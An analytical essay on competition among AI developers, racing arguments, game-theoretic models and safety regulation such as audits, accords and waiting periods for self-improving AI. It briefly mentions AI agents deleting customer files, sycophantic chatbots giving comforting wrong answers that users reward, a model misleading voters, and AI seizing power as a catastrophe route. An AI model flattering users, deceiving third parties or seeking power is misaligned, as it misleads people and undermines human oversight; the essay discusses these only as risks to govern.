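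Suppose a developer charges $5 for work that costs it $2 in computing power, and earns $3 billion a year from the difference. If it spends $10 billion on training its next model, it loses $7 billion that year, even though it sells nothing below cost. Much of AI developers' spending is of this kind. A free chatbot is more likely to involve predatory pricing, since every answer costs the developer money, but ads or new subscribers can cover that cost.

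Recovering the losses would also be hard at present, because a company that drove out one rival would still face several others and open models. The losses therefore don't fit the legal definition well so far. The case would be stronger against a company that used profits from another business to keep its prices below running costs until its rivals left, particularly if customers had become too dependent on it to switch.

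### Harms that buyers can and can't see

When customers notice a harm, they can switch suppliers, so competition gives developers a reason to prevent it. If an AI agent deletes a company's files, for example, the company will probably look for another supplier. Tsoy's travel agencies are an example of this kind of competition.

When buyers don't notice a harm, competition may reward it. Someone who gets a comforting but wrong answer about a symptom may rate it highly and come back. A company that corrected the answer would have to hope its users eventually learned the difference. Markets with many such buyers come close to Akerlof and Shiller's phishing equilibrium. But buyers can start to notice these harms. People who compare several chatbots' answers to the same question can spot a slant that no single answer would reveal. A published test for sycophancy would let buyers compare products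 before they become attached to one.

Better information helps outsiders much less than it helps buyers. In El and Zou's election task, the candidate would be the buyer, but the model would mislead voters. A campaign that discovered its model was making false claims might be embarrassed, or it might be pleased if the claims won votes. Similarly, a bank will pay for an AI system that keeps its own data safe, but has little reason to pay extra for one that refuses to break into somebody else's computers.

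## Is the fear of coming second a good reason to develop AI fast?

People who want to develop AI fast give three reasons for not coming second. A company that comes second may lose its customers. A careful company may lose its influence over careless ones. The United States may lose its lead over China. Each reason depends on different facts, so evidence against one can leave the others unaffected. Another argument for speed, which doesn't involve rivals, is that people will die while they wait for the medicines AI might discover.

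### Keeping the customers

The commercial argument has three premises:

1. The first company to offer a new AI product keeps many of its customers.
2. Hurrying makes a company more likely to be first.
3. The company gains more from this than hurrying costs it.

So the company should hurry. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reports that Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, pushed its AI team to work 60-hour weeks and said this was necessary to win the race to AGI.

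The first premise is the weakest, since the advantages of being first usually fade and the leading AI model tends to change every few months. A lead that short justifies only modest risks, unless the company has good reason to think its next lead will last longer.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that hurrying is good for the company, not for everybody else. And if its rivals hurry just as much, even the company may gain nothing.

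### A careful company at the frontier

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that a version of the safety argument led to the founding of Anthropic. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Others will build powerful AI whether or not a careful company does.
2. A careful company at the frontier can make the others more careful, because they copy its published safety methods and compete with it for staff. It can also study the strongest models.
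3. The company stays careful while it competes.
4. It does more to make the others careful than to speed them up.

So a careful company should stay at or near the frontier, but it doesn't have to come first. Amodei says a company can influence the others without leading, though less powerfully, and he denies that his idea means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

The need to study the strongest models is a weaker reason to build them than it sounds, because outsiders can evidently study them too. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.

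The record on the third premise is mixed. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, partly because of its competitors, but it delayed a model in November. Karpf points out that the company has boasted of a potential market worth $30 trillion, and questions whether such an industry should regulate itself.

Amodei concedes the problem with the fourth premise when he writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field." Suppose AGI would arrive in five years with a 20 percent risk of disaster, and each year of safety research before then cuts the risk by a fifth. A careful company enters, and its example cuts the risk by a quarter. If its entry also brings AGI forward by a year, the lost research raises the risk to 25 percent and the company's example lowers it to about 19 percent, so the company has done slightly more good than harm. If its entry brings AGI forward by two years,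 the risk ends up at about 23 percent, and the company should have stayed out.

Nobody knows the real figures for Anthropic. Amodei thinks the company's record supports the strategy, but we can't observe how fast or how carefully other developers would have worked without it.

The argument also assumes that careful developers can make powerful AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If the assumption is false, a careful company is another company building something dangerous. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that.

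### If America slows down and China doesn't

People who disagree about much else support the national argument. "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," Amodei wrote in November, in the same essay that called for slowing down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump making the argument in September: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Leavy sided with Trump against Amodei in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

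Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the argument before criticizing it. Its premises are:

1. Developers could build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI when its rivals don't will have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world.
3. National security depends on which country gets that advantage.
4. Another country is racing to get it, or probably will.

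So a country should race, which means putting speed ahead of almost everything else in its AI policy.

Abraham and colleagues, who work at the RAND Corporation, turned this situation into a model. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI. That country receives A, and the other, which can only adopt the winner's AGI, receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c, which stands for the shared danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

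$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25 percent. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning by 25 percentage points, which is worth 0.25 × 80 = 20. If c is 10, both countries accelerate and each expects 50, though each would expect 60 if neither accelerated. If c is 30, each is willing to keep to the baseline pace as long as it expects the other to. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, however large c is.

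The first result depends on there being a single winner. If the loser soon built its own AGI and B were 80, accelerating alone would be worth only 5, and a danger of 10 would be enough to end the dilemma.

The second result assumes that the danger is as great when one country accelerates as when both do, so holding back alone makes nobody safer. Suppose instead that each country that accelerates adds a separate loss of 30. A country would then expect 10 from holding back and 0 from accelerating if its rival accelerates. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility among the model's limitations, along with the chance that coming second is an advantage.

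### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be decisive. A country might have to be far ahead of its rival, and the rival could prevent that by stealing models or sabotaging data centres. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in AI models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

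Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think supporters of racing underestimate the danger. They list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe: AI could seize power for itself, somebody could use AI to take over, a rival could start a war to avoid being dominated, a series of disruptions could bring down society, or people could gradually hand over power to AI. Making AI reliably obey its makers would directly remove only the first. Racing also makes safety research less useful, because discovering that a model is dangerous helps little if you aren't willing to stop.

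They summarize their case in a table that scores what each choice is worth to a country. They lower two of the original scores, one because the advantage may not be decisive and the other because a race is so dangerous.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

With the original scores, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. With the new scores, racing is no better than holding back if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race, unless its own choice affected the rival's.

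Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that racing makes the rival more likely to race, and acknowledge that the table leaves this out. They intended only the order of the scores to matter, but the numbers can illustrate how strong this effect must be to make holding back the better choice. Suppose the rival has a 20 percent chance of racing if a country holds back. Holding back is then worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Racing is worth less than that if it raises the rival's chance of racing above 30 percent.

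They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, a certainty they find unrealistic. The evidence on China mostly supports them. Rendall and colleagues report that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) first. They add that it may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed some exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China.

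But a government could hide such a programme, and Chinese companies could overtake an American industry that had stopped even if they weren't racing to superintelligence. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. The risk of being overtaken is a good argument against a long halt by one country, but a much weaker argument against going somewhat slower.

Some people answer the safety objection by saying that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose forecast of AI's next decade has reportedly influenced American policymakers, argued in June 2024 that a country with "a healthy lead" could use part of it for extra safety work and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might go to war first or refuse the rules, that an American monopoly could empower an American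 dictator, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be safe. They admit that a preventive war is far from certain, because both countries have nuclear weapons and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

Racing for a lead also reduces the time available for safety work. Suppose AGI would take four years at an ordinary pace but two years in a race, and the winner finishes six months ahead. The winner can spend those six months on safety but has already lost two years that could have gone to safety work. Racing is a bad trade unless the rival would have raced anyway.

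Amodei proposes slowing down while restricting China's access to chips. In his September essay, he writes that coordinating the pace of development could give developers more time without sacrificing the American lead. If that works, the US can stay ahead of China without going as fast as possible. But China may see the restrictions as part of a race, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count slowing competitors as one of the two main aims of racing.

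### What waiting costs

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Bostrom (2026) generalises from losses like this one in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing, so he compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, they have 1,400, which is how long they would live on average if everyone's yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a risk of failure x, building it raises life expectancy when

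$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

so any risk below 97 percent would be worth taking. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33 percent. If life were also twice as good, for instance because everyone was richer, it would be 67 percent.

This compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make it safer. Suppose that each year, safety work cuts the risk by a tenth and a person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying.

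- If the risk is 50 percent, waiting a year lowers it by 5 points. The wait costs a person only about 1.25 points, because half of those who die in the meantime would have died in the disaster anyway. Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of just over nine years.
- If the risk is 20 percent, a year's wait gains and costs about 2 points, and the best wait is about eight months.
- If the risk is 5 percent, it is best not to wait at all.

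Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly to AGI and then perhaps pausing briefly before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

These calculations don't involve a rival. A government that ruled the whole world would face the same choice, because people would die at the same rate while it waited. The argument also gives nobody a reason to finish first, since a cure saves the same lives whoever discovers it. A race may even prevent the pause that Bostrom recommends. He likes the idea of a leading developer using up its lead on extra precautions, but says leads are currently only a few months.

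Bostrom explicitly counts only people alive now, which is the main weakness of his argument. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, considers humanity's survival instead and concludes that delay tends to help if AI is more dangerous than the other threats it could protect us from, such as engineered diseases.

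The best launch date also differs from person to person, because the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy. But not everyone with fewer years left wants to hurry. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, calls arguments like Bostrom's abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Which arguments survive?

| | If leads are short | If the rival might hold back | If hurrying endangers everyone |
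|---|---|---|---|
| **Commercial** | Much weaker | Survives, since AI companies clearly do compete | Survives only as advice to the company |
| **Safety** | Survives, since the company needs only to be near the front | Weaker, since its entry may start or speed up a race | Survives if its good influence outweighs the speed it adds |
| **National** | Fails if only a long lead is decisive | Much weaker, since racing may provoke the rival | Survives only if losing would be worse than the added danger |
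| **Waiting costs lives** | Survives | Survives | Depends on the size of the risk and how fast safety work reduces it |

The national argument is strongest when a country knows that its rival will race regardless and that a small lead will be decisive. Neither seems true of the United States and China at present. The safety argument and a modest version of the national one are still good reasons not to fall far behind. But a developer can stay close to the front without skipping precautions to be first, particularly if its rivals are also willing to slow down.

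## What could change the incentives?

In the battery example, both firms went back to testing once a regulator set a fine of more than $10 million for skipping it. Other remedies can have the same effect by reducing what a careless firm gains at a careful one's expense, making firms pay for harm to outsiders, or slowing all firms equally.

### Minimum standards

A minimum standard forbids companies from releasing a product that fails a safety test, so they gain nothing by rushing to release an unsafe one first. This works only if someone knows how to test for the danger and companies lose more by breaking the rule than they gain.

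The penalty must also account for companies that don't get caught. If a shortcut is worth $2 billion to a developer and regulators discover one shortcut in four, the penalty has to exceed $8 billion to make the shortcut unprofitable on average. That is 16 percent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year.

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators, and disclose results and incidents. Quartz (2026) reports that penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

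Existing laws are weaker or vaguer. California requires developers to disclose information but not to pass a quality test, as Qi (2026) points out in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*. The European Union's AI Act requires adversarial testing and incident reports for the most powerful models, but the bodies writing its technical standards have repeatedly fallen behind schedule. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the duty to report depends on one definition whose scope is unclear. OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of shared software, and LawAI thinks the unclear definition may be part of the reason.

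### Charging for the harm

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, and a safety tax makes it pay beforehand. Either can make firms count the neighbours' losses, which the battery makers ignored, among their own costs.

Liability works poorly for disasters that do more damage than the company can pay for. Suppose again that a developer could lose at most $50 billion in a disaster that costs society $1 trillion. A shortcut that adds one percentage point to the chance of this disaster does $10 billion of harm on average, but adds only $500 million to the developer's expected loss. If the shortcut is worth $2 billion to the developer, the developer takes it. Liability works better for smaller accidents, if victims can trace the harm to a particular model.

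A tax could charge the full $10 billion in advance, so the developer couldn't avoid it by going bankrupt. But setting the tax would require estimating that one percentage point, which nobody can do reliably for advanced AI.

Qi's model shows another limit to taxes. Two developers each decide when to release an AI system that gets better and safer the longer they work on it. In the main example, the first to release gets 70 percent of the market and the other gets 30 percent. Each would rather release first with a system worth only 43 percent as much as the finished one than release the finished one second, since 70 percent of 43 is about 30.

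A tax equal to the harm makes an unfinished model much less profitable but barely affects a finished one, so developers work longer before releasing a model early. They still release it as soon as its after-tax value reaches 43 percent of its value when finished, because that threshold depends only on how they split the market.

The table converts Qi's release times into the quality of the released model, where 100 is perfect.

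| | Quality at release |
|---|---|
| **No rule** | 32 |
| **Compulsory wait, with the model frozen meanwhile** | 17 |
| **Tax equal to the harm** | 54 |
| **Agreement that the developers can enforce** | 91 |
| **Minimum standard, set at the best level for society** | 93 |

The compulsory wait backfires because developers have to submit the model before the wait begins and can't improve it afterwards. They race to submit, which makes the model worse. If they could keep working during the wait, the rule would improve quality instead.

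Qi concludes that a tax needs to be combined with a minimum standard, but in the model a correctly set standard achieves the best outcome without a tax. A better argument for using both is that a regulator will probably set the standard somewhat wrong, and a tax gives developers a reason to exceed it.

The model also assumes that the qualities customers pay for are the ones that make AI safe. Waiting therefore raises the developers' joint profits, which is why their own agreement does so well. If customers couldn't see a danger, or if it grew as the AI became more capable, the developers would have much less reason to agree to wait.

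### Making safety cheaper

A battery maker that skips testing gains $20 million at its rival's expense because testing takes months. If a public laboratory invented a test that took a week, this gain might shrink to $5 million. That is less than the $10 million of damage a firm does to itself by skipping testing, so both firms would test even without a penalty for skipping it.

Governments could pay for AI safety research and publish it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, so that it can advise officials and developers. Anthropic's framework also calls for public spending to make biological and cyber attacks harder, which would protect people even if some developers ignored the research.

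Developers still compete when safety becomes easier to achieve, and they may use some of the benefit to go faster. In Gan's scenario, when safety research becomes more productive, racing labs speed up and lose between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk. Most of the reduction remains, so this is a poor argument against public research, but a good reason not to rely on it alone. Some safety measures, such as OpenAI's monitoring, also keep using computing power after they have been invented, and whoever adopts them has to pay for it.

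### Promises that rivals can check

According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), developers are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another and would all benefit greatly from cooperating. It also helps if a developer that cooperates alone loses little, if one that exploits a cooperative rival gains little, and if all developers do badly when nobody cooperates.

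These factors, apart from trust, correspond to the four profits Alder could earn, which were $50 million, $20 million, $60 million and $30 million. Trust alone would not lead Alder to test, because Alder earns $10 million more by skipping tests whatever Birch does. But suppose the firms sign a contract that fines a firm $15 million if it skips tests while the other runs them. Alder would then earn $45 million instead of $60 million by skipping tests when Birch runs them, so it will test if it is more than two thirds sure that Birch will.

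Suppose Alder can also detect cheating early and limit its losses, so that it earns 25 instead of 20 when Birch cheats. Alder then needs to be only half sure that Birch won't cheat. Inspections can therefore help even when the firms don't fully trust each other.

Voluntary promises may also avoid unnecessary rules. In the short race that Han and colleagues modelled in 2019, developers did better as a group by ignoring safety when the risk of a setback was below 33 percent. Below that level, a regulator that punished every unsafe developer would leave the group worse off.

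Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) studied voluntary but binding safety promises, with punishment only for developers that broke them, in *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development*. These promises led to good outcomes in a short race whether the risk was low or high, because developers could commit to safety when it was worth it to them and otherwise make no promise.

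That freedom is valuable when developers bear the risk themselves, but much less so when a failure would harm outsiders, because a developer could decline to promise anything and leave others to suffer the consequences. The punishment is also essential. Qi finds that if developers can break a promise without being noticed or punished, they release at the same time as if they had never made it.

### The White House accord

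The most prominent agreement of 2026 has no punishment. On September 29, leaders of six companies (Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI) joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls:

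1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They left open the possibility of turning the measures into law, but the accord creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding." Amodei called it only "a start."

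Under the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a company must "partner with" its outside auditor, which suggests that it chooses its own, as New York's car owners choose a garage. An auditor that finds too many problems may lose business to a more lenient one. A government could remove the incentive to be lenient by assigning auditors to companies. Publishing the results would also help, because rivals could use the audits to verify one another's behaviour, but Gan notes that the accord doesn't require it.

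Audits could still improve safety. Suppose they led every lab in Gan's scenario to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, up from 5 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though the labs would also use more of their computing power to make AI more capable. Devoting the same 25 percent to safety under a common limit on research that makes AI more capable would lower the chance to about 4 percent. The accord sets no such limit, and turning its four layers into law wouldn't add one.

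### Who decides when to slow down?

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by employees of AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." It asked for the ability to slow down but didn't specify when anyone should use it.

The Institute for Progress points out that the statement doesn't justify its claims, and that many policies could count as "pacing." The institute finds good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but less evidence that this is speeding up progress. Anthropic's tests suggested that progress had sped up with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August.

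It therefore proposes setting thresholds in advance. If automated research crossed one, the government would encourage the developer to move staff and computing power from the most dangerous work to safety research or to serving customers. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could agree on such a rule, since those who expect slow progress would expect it to impose little burden. But the thresholds would have to be set so that research crossed them before it became dangerous, and developers would have a reason to make their research appear to be below them.

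### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-level access, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

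Anthropic's own 14-day wait starts when it finishes training a model, and applies to every model that advances the frontier.

To see what such a wait does, suppose a new model would make research b times as fast, and its developer has to wait W days before using it. Research continues at the old speed in the meantime, so the next model is late by

$$W\left(1 - \frac{1}{b}\right)$$

days (as long as that model would take longer than W days to develop at the old speed). If the new model doubles the speed of research, Anthropic's wait costs it 7 days, and the proposed legal wait would cost 30 to 45. If it makes research ten times as fast, the costs rise to about 13 days and 54 to 81 days.

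The rule therefore has the most effect when AI speeds up research the most. Even if AI made research almost instantaneous, a company could complete only about 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, and four to six with the legal wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate. He imagines that AI might need only six more generations once it began to improve itself rapidly. Six of Anthropic's waits would add at most 84 days, while six of the legal waits could add about 12 to 18 months. He has a point about the trial, but Anthropic calls it an experiment, and a company that waits alone loses time to its rivals.

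Developers could weaken the legal version by releasing several modest improvements instead of one "much stronger" model. They could also declare a model finished early to start the waiting period, then keep improving it while they wait. To prevent this, a regulator would need to know how each company uses its unreleased models, so the speed limit probably depends on Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the companies.

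Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI also wants to pace AI development, and the Institute for Progress lists Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among the industry leaders who have suggested they would support this. OpenAI published its own framework for governing frontier AI in June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the framework was much more detailed about preemption, in which federal rules override state rules, than about how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who should assess the models. Anthropic's plan would leave state rules in place unless Congress passed something at least as strict.

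### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Some critics see these proposals as regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of it.

The worry is reasonable, because rules often cost small companies proportionally more. Safety tests that cost $50 million a year would take 0.1 percent of a developer's revenue if it earns $50 billion a year, but half if it earns $100 million. The detail on preemption in OpenAI's framework is also what one would expect if the company had started with the parts that suited it.

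Rules that cover only the most capable models would spare most small companies, since training such a model already costs far more than $50 million. They could still burden a newcomer that had raised enough to train one but had few customers. A waiting period for all companies delays them equally and leaves their order unchanged, so a leader can support it without risking its position. That fits Karpf's suspicion of Anthropic's motives, but it doesn't make the rule a bad one.

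Sacks welcomed the White House accord, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. But under the accord, six large companies meet to write standards for their own industry, which creates a similar danger of capture and receives less public scrutiny than legislation.

Their meetings may also cause problems under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring for this concern. An agreement to do less research could harm customers much as an agreement to produce less would, because it could deprive them of better products. Gan also cites US Department of Justice guidance under which officials weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying joint standards instead of automatically condemning them. He thinks the law should distinguish agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output.

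Antitrust exemptions call for care because, in Tsoy's model, firms that maximized their joint profit spent less on protecting customers than firms that competed. Companies that met to discuss catastrophic risks might also quietly agree to stop competing on ordinary reliability. A law that limited every developer's speed would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. It would also bind companies that were unwilling to join an agreement.

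### Developers abroad

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than the American lead. Five 60-day waits could use up a nine-month lead, assuming AI was doing nearly all of the research by then.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." Lifland would prefer that the United States stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume at the slowest pace that kept it from losing. This plan gives China more reason to negotiate than an open-ended promise to stay ahead would, but it depends on the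 United States recognizing that the talks had failed before it lost its lead.

Any agreement would also need reliable checks. The Institute for Progress proposes a consortium of government and industry to develop them, and a data centre built so that outsiders can fully verify how it is used. It also wants intelligence agencies to find ways of monitoring other countries' computing power without their help. These tools would make a deal easier to enforce, and the monitoring would be useful even without one. It recommends that, in the meantime, the United States tighten controls on chips to preserve its lead and talk with China about guidelines for managing rapid advances in AI.

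A domestic limit could still be worthwhile if it were shorter than the American lead over China. In Gan's scenario, even a delay of at most 12 months reduces the risk considerably, although his model leaves out foreign developers. The argument about China is therefore strongest against long pauses. It is weak against safety measures that take a few days, or security that makes it harder for China to steal American models.

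### What less competition would cost

Rules that drove companies out of the market would also have drawbacks. Corrigan warns that the American AI industry could become a "digital monoculture," in which a few developers make nearly identical products with the same weaknesses. That would be a safety problem as well as an economic one, because an attack or hidden flaw that affected one model might affect them all. If every firm pursued the same approach, the industry could also miss a better one that a foreign competitor had found.

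But Corrigan cites research in which competition increased innovation up to a point and then reduced it, because firms with low profits have less to invest and rivals can quickly copy what they invent. His remedies include open channels for selling AI products and more competition among suppliers of computing power, neither of which requires developers to race towards more dangerous models.

A safety standard needn't reduce the number of companies, but a limit on the speed of AI development restricts one form of competition. Patients would also wait longer for any medicine that a more advanced AI might have discovered. These drawbacks would be smaller if the limit applied only to the riskiest research. Developers could then use more of their computing power to serve customers and find new uses for their existing models, and they would still compete on price and reliability.
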